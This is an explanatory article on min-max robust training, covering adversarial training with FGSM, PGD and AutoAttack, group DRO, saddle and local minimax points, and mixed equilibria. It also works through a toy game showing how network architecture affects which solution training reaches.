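# How network architecture affects the solutions reached in min-max robust training

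## What does robust training ask a network to solve?

Robust training methods fit a neural network to perform well in the worst case within a stated range of conditions, not only on average. This is a min-max problem in which training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to minimize the largest loss an adversary can cause by choosing from a fixed set of options. The architecture, which stays fixed during training, consists of the network's layers, their width, their connections and their activation functions. Because the problem is not convex in the parameters, training can end at solutions of different quality, and the architecture can affect which one it reaches.

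The standard example is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of an image, scores each class, and answers with the highest-scoring one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked one such classifier, GoogLeNet, by adding a perturbation to a photograph of a panda. The perturbation had size 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. According to OpenAI, the attacker calculates the perturbation to make the network label the image a gibbon with high confidence. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against such attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard of classifier robustness lists a conventionally trained network tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.00% of attacked ones when the attacker may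 shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training places a maximisation inside that average. For $n$ training images, the objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard reads

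$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the network, $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\ell$ for the loss and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation, whose size is limited by $\varepsilon$. Most work measures size by the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so the adversary may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$.

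The adversary sees $\theta$, then chooses a separate perturbation for each image to maximize the loss. The robust loss is the average of these maximum losses. If it is close to zero, no perturbation within the limit, even one that no known attack can find, can raise the loss much on the training images.

The inner maximisation holds $\theta$ fixed and searches for the worst $\delta$. In a linear model with score $w\cdot x+b$, a perturbation changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. The largest possible change is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which the adversary gets by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues extended this to networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises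 the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst $\delta$ exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a single step can miss the worst point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back to the limit any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon=8$, one step of adversarial training goes as follows:

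1. Draw a batch of training images and start each from a random point within the limit.
2. Keep $\theta$ fixed and take seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to $\theta$, and move $\theta$ a short way downhill.

The next batch then faces a fresh attack on the new parameters.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, but in their runs the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the robust loss, which assumes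 the strongest possible attack, from a surrogate loss, which uses the attack that training actually runs. That attack picks only one of the perturbations the adversary may make, so the surrogate loss can never exceed the robust loss, and a low training loss can reflect a weak attack.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has the same min-max form with a much simpler adversary. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a helpful but unreliable clue. Bird type and background together define four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa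 and colleagues trained a network on the average loss, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on test images overall but 60.0% on the worst group.

In group DRO the adversary leaves the images alone and chooses how much each group counts. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$, and $q_g$ for its weight, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

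For fixed $\theta$, the sum is linear in $q$. Suppose the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4. Any choice of weights gives a weighted mean of these losses, which cannot exceed 1.4, so the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the last group. The objective therefore equals the loss of the worst-off group, and finding it only requires comparing the four losses.

The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts weight between groups gradually. After each example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on $\theta$ scaled by that group's weight. An earlier algorithm selected the worst group outright at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their convergence guarantee for the gradual algorithm covers only convex losses.

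### Convex and non-convex problems

A convex function has the shape of a bowl. Stretch a string between any two points on its surface, and the string never dips below the surface. In symbols, for any two parameter settings $A$ and $B$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$L(\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B)\ \le\ \alpha L(A)+(1-\alpha)L(B).$$

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and a ball rolling downhill in it settles at the lowest level wherever it starts. A non-convex function can have many valleys, passes and ledges, so where the ball settles depends on its starting point and route. A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl. A linear function is both convex and concave.

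Adding an adversary keeps a convex loss convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. The non-convexity in robust training therefore comes from the network. For logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$, the loss under the exact worst perturbation is $\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is convex in $w$ and $b$, so when a linear classifier is trained robustly, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

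One cause is that hidden units, the intermediate units between input and output, have no fixed order. Swap two units of the same layer along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly the same function from a different point in parameter space. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the number of such copies as the product of the factorials of the layer widths, provided that no two units in a layer are identical. A single hidden layer of ten units already has 3,628,800. If the loss were convex, the average of two equally good copies would be at least as good as either. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) contains a two-weight example where this fails:

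$$L(w_1,w_2)=\log\Big(\tfrac12\big[(w_1+w_2-3)^2+(w_1w_2-2)^2\big]+1\Big).$$

The loss is zero at $(1,2)$ and at $(2,1)$, but about 0.03 halfway between them, at $(1.5,1.5)$. In real networks the rise can be large. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that a straight line between two permuted versions of a trained network tends to cross a high loss barrier.

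Layers also multiply one another's weights. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, and its loss is $(aw-1)^2$. The settings $(w,a)=(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ both fit perfectly, but their average has a product of 25/16 and a loss of about 0.32. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that, for certain common activation functions, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

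Because of these symmetries, the loss is not convex, but no symmetric copy of a solution is better than another, since all the copies compute the same function. The loss could still have valleys of unequal depth for other reasons. For ordinary training, *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proves, under a simplifying independence assumption, that the loss is non-convex but every local minimum is global. Sharma and colleagues examined the conjecture that permutations account for all the barriers between trained networks. They judged that earlier experiments supported only a weak form, in which some reordering removes the barrier between any given pair, and not the stronger claim that the whole landscape becomes convex once one allows for reordering. Neither result concerns the robust loss.

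The loss is not concave in the adversary's perturbation, because it depends on the perturbation through every layer of the network. If it were concave, any local maximum would be a global one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image, they found many distinct maxima, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them, which cannot happen with a concave function. The maxima had nearly equal losses, so extra restarts gained the attacker little, though the experiment could not exclude an isolated higher maximum. In group DRO, the loss is linear in the group weights and hence concave, so only the network's parameters make the problem difficult. A game that is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser has, under mild conditions, a saddle point, where neither player gains by moving alone. Adversarial training of a network lacks both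 properties, and group DRO lacks convexity.

### Width, depth and activation

Gao and colleagues write a plain network as a recursion. The first layer forms $x^{(0)}=Ax$ from the input, each of $H$ hidden layers computes

$$x^{(h)}=\sigma\big(W^{(h)}x^{(h-1)}\big),$$

and the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. The depth is the number of layers, here set by $H$. The width $m$ is the number of units in each. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on every unit separately; the most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values by zero. Without it the matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and a network of any depth could compute only linear functions.

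Doubling a network's depth doubles the number of matrices $W^{(h)}$, while doubling its width quadruples the number of weights in each, from 10,000 at width 100 to 40,000 at width 200. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and their width is the number of filters. Many also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. WideResNet-28-10, which is common in the robustness literature, is a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the filters of a basic version. Mądry and colleagues observe that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the lowest robust loss that any parameters can achieve depends on the architecture. Larger networks did better in their experiments.

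### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, so the figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under a stronger standard test.

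That test is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein designed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) after finding that PGD could badly overstate robustness. Two of the causes are PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to one and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not change the network's answers, but it made PGD effective again on one published defence. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative.

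AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's output. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a "minimal test" for new defences, not a final one, and *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites attacks tailored to a particular defence where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness.

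AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports it alongside FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit and found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack; the most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%. Group DRO avoids the problem of weak attacks because an evaluator can score each group of test images and take the lowest accuracy. This worst-group accuracy is its counterpart to robust accuracy.

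## What counts as a solution when the objective is not convex?

The term "saddle point" has two meanings in work on robust training. In game theory, it is an equilibrium between two players with opposed interests. In ordinary optimisation, it is a flat point on the loss surface from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, the origin of $x^2-y^2$ is an equilibrium if a minimiser controls $x$ and a maximiser controls $y$, because neither gains by moving. If a single minimiser controls both, it can lower the function by changing $y$, so the origin is a saddle point only in the second sense.

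A point where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others is more clearly called a "pass", which leaves "saddle point" for the equilibrium of the min-max problem. For example, the one-unit network with loss $(aw-1)^2$ has a pass at $a=w=0$, where both derivatives are zero and the loss is 1. Moving the two weights in the same direction lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. This point cannot be an equilibrium because the problem has no adversary. The robust loss can also have passes, because it is a function of the network's parameters alone.

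### Equilibrium and the order of play

Write $x$ for the minimiser's choice, $y$ for the maximiser's, and $f(x,y)$ for the amount the minimiser pays. In adversarial training, $x$ stands for the parameters $\theta$, $y$ for the perturbations of all the training images, and $f$ for the average loss. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, if

$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ f(x,y^*)$$

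for every $x$ and $y$ the players may choose. At a local saddle point, or local Nash equilibrium, the inequalities need to hold only for small moves.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives derivative tests for local saddle points. If $f$ is smooth and neither player is at the edge of its allowed range, every local saddle point is a stationary point, meaning that both gradients are zero. The matrices of second derivatives must also satisfy $f_{xx}\succeq 0$ (no downward bend in any direction of $x$) and $f_{yy}\preceq 0$ (no upward bend in any direction of $y$). A stationary point where both inequalities are strict is a local saddle point.

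Some simple games have no saddle point, not even a local one. One example is $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where both gradients vanish only at the peaks and troughs of the sine. The function depends only on the sum $x+y$, so it has the same curvature in $x$ as in $y$. At a peak both second derivatives are $-1$, so the minimiser can lower $f$ by moving. At a trough both are $+1$, so the maximiser can raise $f$ by moving.

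The result of this game depends on who moves first. If the minimiser commits to an $x$ first, the maximiser can always pick a $y$ that brings the sine to 1, so $\min_x\max_y f=1$. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser can bring the sine to $-1$, so $\max_y\min_x f=-1$. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the second value can never exceed the first. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) explain in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that a saddle point requires the two values to be equal, so the order of play makes no difference to the result of a game that has one.

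In adversarial training, the adversary chooses perturbations after seeing the network, so Jin and colleagues treat it as a sequential game. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to commit to perturbations before knowing the network. The value of the reversed game can be lower than the loss a real attacker can cause, so it does not guarantee robustness.

Group DRO can lack a saddle point too, although its adversary faces a linear problem. Zhang and colleagues give the game $f(x,y)=x^4/4-x^2/2+xy$, which has a best first move for each player but no saddle point. It becomes a group DRO problem if two groups have the losses

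$$L_1(x)=\tfrac{x^4}{4}-\tfrac{x^2}{2}+x,\qquad L_2(x)=\tfrac{x^4}{4}-\tfrac{x^2}{2}-x,$$

and $y$ is the difference between their weights, $q_1-q_2$. (Adding a constant to both would make the losses positive and change nothing else.) At $x=0$ both losses are zero, and any other $x$ gives one group a positive loss, so $x=0$ is best for the worst-off group. But no choice of weights keeps the minimiser there. With equal weights it prefers $x=1$ or $x=-1$, where the average loss is $-1/4$ but one group has a loss of $3/4$. With unequal weights it moves in the direction that helps the heavier group. The most robust parameters in this example do not minimise any fixed weighting of the groups.

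### Local solutions when the adversary replies

When one player moves first, the natural definition of a solution uses the worst-case payoff $\varphi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$, which in adversarial training is the robust loss. A global minimax point is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ in which $x^*$ minimises $\varphi$ and $y^*$ maximises $f(x^*,y)$. One always exists if $f$ is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. The perturbations come from such a set, but the network's parameters are usually unbounded. If a network can classify every perturbed training image correctly, multiplying its scores by larger and larger factors drives the cross-entropy towards zero without reaching it, so the robust loss has no minimum.

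Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local minimax point if there are a $\delta_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to0$ as $\delta\to0$, such that for every $\delta\le\delta_0$ and all $x$ and $y$ within distance $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

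$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(\delta)} f(x,y').$$

The left inequality is the same as for a local saddle point. In the right inequality, the maximiser can now choose a new response to the minimiser's small move. The function $h$ lets the maximiser move further than the minimiser did, as long as the size of its response also shrinks to zero as the minimiser's move does.

The gradients must again vanish if no limits bind, but the curvature test changes. Suppose $f_{yy}$ is strictly negative and the minimiser takes a small step $u$ away from a stationary point. To leading order, the maximiser's best reply is the step $-f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}u$, where $f_{yx}$ holds the mixed second derivatives. Substituting this reply into the second-order expansion of $f$ gives a change of

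$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}\big(f_{xx}-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}\big)u.$$

The matrix in brackets, called the Schur complement, is the curvature of the payoff once the adversary has adapted. At a local minimax point, it cannot be negative in any direction. If it is positive in every direction at a stationary point with $f_{yy}\prec0$, that point is a local minimax point.

For $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$, both gradients vanish at the origin. The origin is not a local saddle point, because $f_{xx}=-2$ and the minimiser would gain by moving if the maximiser stayed still. It is a local minimax point, because the Schur complement is positive: $-2-5\cdot(-\tfrac12)\cdot5=10.5$. When the minimiser moves to a small $x$, the maximiser replies with $y=\tfrac52x$, and the payoff rises to $\tfrac{21}{4}x^2$. The definition needs $h$ because this reply is two and a half times as far from the origin as the minimiser's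 move. The origin is also the global minimax point when both choices are limited to $[-1,1]$, a game that Jiang and Chen work through in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*.

Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, and under the smoothness condition every local minimax point is stationary, but neither converse holds. Apart from degenerate cases, local minimax points are also the points where gradient descent-ascent can stably converge if the maximiser moves far faster than the minimiser.

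These derivative tests do not fit adversarial training exactly. In the linear model of a classifier, the worst perturbation changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, and the gradient with respect to the perturbation is not zero there. A ReLU network also has kinks where second derivatives do not exist. Jiang and Chen extend the conditions to such problems by using directional derivatives, which measure the change in $f$ along each direction in which a player may still move.

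### A best solution that is not stationary

Away from the edges of the domain, a global minimum of a smooth function is always stationary, but a global solution of a smooth min-max game need not be. Jin and colleagues give the example $f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y$, with the minimiser choosing $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and the maximiser choosing $y$ in $[-2\pi,2\pi]$. At $x=0$ the maximiser has two equally good replies, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, each giving a payoff of 1. If $x$ increases slightly, the reply near $\pi$ becomes better, and if $x$ decreases, the reply near $-\pi$ does. The worst-case payoff near $x=0$ is therefore roughly $1+0.63|x|$, a V with its lowest point at $x=0$.

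Both $(0,\pi)$ and $(0,-\pi)$ are global minimax points. The slope of $f$ in $x$ is $0.2y$, about $0.63$ at the first point and $-0.63$ at the second. Neither point is stationary, so neither is a local minimax point. A minimiser that looks only at the current reply $y=\pi$ will step to the left, where the reply $y=-\pi$ is worse for it. The local definition does not account for this switch between replies because the maximiser has to jump from one peak to another, however small the minimiser's move.

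The same thing can leave a game with no local minimax point. For $f(x,y)=y^2-2xy$ with both variables in $[-1,1]$, the maximiser always does best at $y=1$ or $y=-1$. At either end, the minimiser can lower the payoff with a small move, and the maximiser can recover the loss only by jumping to the other end. Jin and colleagues show that a global minimax point is also a local one if every local maximum of the inner problem is global and $f$ is strongly concave around each. The nearly equal maxima that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD do not meet this condition, since a small change in the parameters can change which is highest.

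The robust loss can therefore have kinks at good parameter settings. This makes the size of the gradient a poor measure of closeness to a solution. On the V above, the slope is $0.63$ at $x=0.5$ and still $0.63$ at $x=0.001$. A common remedy is to smooth the robust loss with the Moreau envelope,

$$\varphi_\lambda(x)=\min_{x'}\Big\{\varphi(x')+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|x-x'\|^2\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. This rounds off the bottom of the V, so that the slope shrinks towards zero near the minimum. A small gradient of $\varphi_\lambda$ means that $x$ lies close to a point where $\varphi$ itself is nearly stationary, with kinks allowed. That is the usual meaning of an approximate stationary point of the robust loss.

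Jin and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such points if every attack comes within $\eta$ of the true maximum. After $T$ steps, the expected squared gradient norm of the smoothed loss is at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ plus $4\ell\eta$, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient of $f$ can change. A weak attack therefore leaves an error term that longer training does not remove. The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth, which is not true of a ReLU network, and no value of $\eta$ is known for PGD.

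### Pure and mixed equilibria in classification

In the V-shaped example, suppose the maximiser tosses a fair coin to choose between $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. The average payoff is then 1 whatever the minimiser does, so the minimiser has no reason to leave $x=0$. A probability distribution over moves is called a mixed strategy, and a single fixed move is called a pure strategy. Randomising also gives $\sin(x+y)$ an equilibrium. If each player draws its number uniformly from a full period, the average payoff is zero and neither player can change it alone. The order of play does not matter when a mixed equilibrium exists, and a 1952 theorem of Glicksberg, cited by Jin and colleagues, guarantees one whenever the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets.

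Whether classification needs randomisation depends on how the attacker is penalised for moving points. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a two-class game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, with the error rate as the payoff. If there is no penalty, a trivial pure equilibrium can exist. In their example, each class follows a bell curve on a line. The adversary shifts every point as far as it can towards the decision boundary, even when the shift causes no error, and the boundary remains the best one for the shifted data.

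They then gave the adversary a small penalty, either for the share of points it moves or for the average distance it moves them, and proved that no pure equilibrium exists. The adversary now moves only the points it can get misclassified. Under the first penalty, it moves all the positive examples out of the strip just inside the classifier's positive region and leaves any negative examples there. The classifier then gains by relabelling the strip as negative, after which the old attack is no longer the best one. An attack designed without knowledge of the classifier is therefore strictly weaker than one tailored to it.

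That result depends on the penalty. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that approximate pure equilibria do exist in the standard game, where the adversary has a distance limit and no penalty. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves a minimax theorem for the surrogate losses that training uses in place of the error rate. Both results allow the classifier to be practically any function. A fixed architecture allows only some functions, which can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

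*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the points are negative examples at 0, and the other half are positive examples split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The adversary may move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels a point positive only if it is left of $-\tfrac12$ and one that does so only if it is right of $\tfrac12$. Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack.

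If the defender picks between the two classifiers at random, the adversary can still fool both on the positive examples by moving those examples to 0. But it must move each negative example left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier, so the error rate falls to $3/4$. If the adversary also chooses left or right at random, neither side can improve, and their strategies form a mixed equilibrium. No pure equilibrium exists between these two classifiers, because if the adversary always moved negative examples in the same direction, the defender would do better with the classifier that direction doesn't fool.

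If we add a third classifier that always answers "negative", its error rate is $1/2$ under every attack. If the adversary moves all the positive examples to 0, where they are indistinguishable from the negative ones, no classifier can do better than $1/2$. These two choices form a pure equilibrium, so neither player needs to randomise. A linear classifier can represent the constant answer by setting its weight to zero, so the original game lacked a pure equilibrium only because its set of classifiers was too narrow.

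The general theorem of Meunier and colleagues applies to a fixed architecture. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first, provided both may randomise. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore exist, and an exact one exists if some distribution over networks attains the lowest possible risk. The error rate meets the conditions on the loss when the network's activation functions are continuous, but cross-entropy is unbounded unless the network's scores are limited.

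A mixed equilibrium is a distribution over networks, but ordinary adversarial training returns only one, so a randomised defence requires training several. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but they gave no certified guarantee against stronger attacks. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and found gains of just over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and the researchers thought the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

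### What "different saddle points" can mean in practice

Two saddle points of the same game cannot differ in robust loss. If $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ are both saddle points, the definition gives

$$f(x_1,y_1)\le f(x_2,y_1)\le f(x_2,y_2)\le f(x_1,y_2)\le f(x_1,y_1),$$

and since the chain ends where it began, all its terms are equal. If two training runs with the same architecture, data and perturbation limit end with different robust training losses, at least one of them has not reached a saddle point. Two architectures define two different games, whose values may of course differ. Two saddle points of one game may also perform differently on new images, which do not enter the training objective.

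When training runs reach different solutions, these are usually different approximate stationary points of the robust loss. A "better saddle point" can rarely mean a strict equilibrium, because the game may not have one and no efficient method is known for finding one in general. Exceptions need special conditions, such as a two-sided PL condition, under which stationary points, global minimax points and saddle points coincide. Training also keeps only the parameters and discards the perturbations, and an evaluator runs new attacks on the finished network. If the training attack is weak, the parameters may be nearly stationary only for the surrogate loss, not for the robust loss.

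Two networks with different parameters can be the same solution. If they differ only by reordered or rescaled hidden units, they compute the same function, so any attack has the same effect on both. In the one-unit example, every point on the curve $aw=1$ is the same solution.

Rescaling also prevents a ReLU network with an active hidden unit from passing the strict curvature test for a local minimax point. Moving along a rescaling curve changes neither the loss nor the adversary's best reply, so the Schur complement is zero in that direction. The network can at most satisfy the weaker condition that no direction has negative curvature.

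To show that two runs reached different solutions, a researcher has to compare what the networks compute: their outputs on the same images, their losses under the same strong attack, and which images each gets wrong. This is the only comparison available between architectures, because a narrow network and a wide one have different numbers of weights.

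## How can the architecture change which solution training reaches?

An architecture can change the outcome of robust training in four ways. It fixes which functions the network can compute. It determines which stationary points the robust loss has and which of them attract training. When several parameter settings fit the training data equally well, it affects which one training reaches. It also makes the inner maximisation easier or harder, which changes the perturbations the network trains on.

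These effects show up differently in the results. If no parameter setting gives a low robust loss, better training cannot achieve one. If a good setting exists but training stops at a worse one, the stationary points are the cause. Two networks with the same robust training loss can still perform differently on new images because training led them to different solutions. If the loss is low under the training attack but high under a stronger one, the inner maximisation was too weak.

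### A toy game with three architectures

The following toy game isolates the effect of stationary points. It does not model any real network, but a reader can check every step by hand. The minimiser's network has a single output $u$, the adversary chooses a number $v$, and the minimiser pays

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(u-3)^2+(u-3)v-\tfrac12v^2.$$

This payoff is convex in $u$ and concave in $v$. Its partial derivatives are $L_u=u-3+v$ and $L_v=u-3-v$. Both are zero only at $(3,0)$, so that point is the game's only saddle point. Setting $L_v$ to zero gives the adversary's best reply, $v=u-3$, and substituting this into $L$ gives the robust loss, $(u-3)^2$.

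The minimiser sets parameters, which the architecture maps to $u$. In the simplest architecture, $u=\theta$, the robust loss has slope $2(\theta-3)$. Gradient descent from $\theta=0$ therefore moves steadily to $\theta=3$, where the loss is 0.

Now let $u=\theta^3-3\theta$. By the chain rule, the slope of the robust loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}(u-3)^2=2(u-3)(3\theta^2-3).$$

At $\theta=0$ the output is again 0, and the slope is $2\cdot(-3)\cdot(-3)=18$, so descent lowers $\theta$. The output rises towards 3, as it should, but training stops at $\theta=-1$ because the factor $3\theta^2-3$ is zero there. At that point $u=2$, the best reply is $v=-1$ and the robust loss is 1.

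This end point passes the derivative test for a strict local saddle point. Write $f(\theta,v)=L(\theta^3-3\theta,v)$. At $(-1,-1)$,

$$f_\theta=(u-3+v)(3\theta^2-3)=0,\qquad f_v=u-3-v=0,$$

$$f_{\theta\theta}=(3\theta^2-3)^2+6\theta(u-3+v)=0+(-6)(-2)=12,\qquad f_{vv}=-1.$$

Neither player gains by a small move, but the minimiser would gain by a large one. Against $v=-1$, moving to $\theta\approx2.196$ makes $u=4$ and cuts the payoff from 1 to $-1$. The point is therefore only a local saddle point, so its value can differ from the true saddle point's value.

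Training from any start below $\theta=1$ ends at this bad point if the steps are small. Training from any start above $\theta=1$ moves to $\theta\approx2.104$, where $u=3$ and the robust loss is 0. The slope is zero at $\theta=1$, where the robust loss has a peak of 25.

A second parameter removes the trap. With $u=\theta_1^3-3\theta_1+\theta_2$, the robust loss has the partial derivatives

$$2(u-3)(3\theta_1^2-3)\quad\text{and}\quad 2(u-3).$$

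The derivative with respect to $\theta_2$ is zero only when $u=3$, so every stationary point now has a robust loss of 0. These points form the curve $\theta_2=3+3\theta_1-\theta_1^3$. Descent from $(0,0)$ ends near $(-0.995,\,1.000)$. The first parameter still moves almost to $-1$, where training got stuck with the previous architecture, and $\theta_2$ then raises the output from 2 to 3.

All three architectures can produce every real number $u$, since the cubic ranges from minus infinity to infinity, so they have the same best robust loss. The adversary also always finds its exact best reply. Therefore, neither what the architectures can represent nor the strength of the attack can explain why one of them fails when training starts at zero.

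The curve of good points also shows how training can reach one equally good solution rather than another. From $(2,0)$, descent ends near $(2.103,\,0.011)$. If the network's output on some unseen image equaled $\theta_2$, this run would give about 0 on that image and the earlier run about 1, despite the same robust training loss. A systematic tendency to reach some of these solutions over others is called implicit bias.

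### Latent games and hidden convexity

The toy belongs to a class of games that Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, call hidden convex-concave games. They have the form

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ L\big(F(\theta),G(\phi)\big),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are smooth maps from each player's parameters to its outputs, and $L$ is convex in the first output and concave in the second. The game $L$, played directly with the outputs, is the latent game. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, a 2023 paper on the same class, distinguishes the "control" variables that the players adjust from the "latent" variables that determine the payoff. Hidden convexity means that the latent game is convex-concave even though the game in the control variables is not.

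A natural standard for a good solution to such a game is that the parameters produce outputs that form a saddle point of the latent game, so that no player would gain even if it could change its output freely. The parameter game can have many other local saddle points where a player's output is stuck, as at $\theta=-1$ in the toy example. Flokas and colleagues point out that the payoff at such points can be arbitrarily far from the value of the latent game.

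The analysis assumes that each output has its own parameters and that the players move continuously along their gradients. A player's parameters then cannot cross a stationary point of its own map from parameters to outputs, whatever the opponent does. A start is "safe" if the player can reach the output that the solution requires without crossing such a point. In the toy example, starts between $-1$ and 1 can produce only outputs between $-2$ and 2, and starts below $-1$ can produce only outputs below 2. The solution requires an output of 3, so training cannot reach it from any of these starts.

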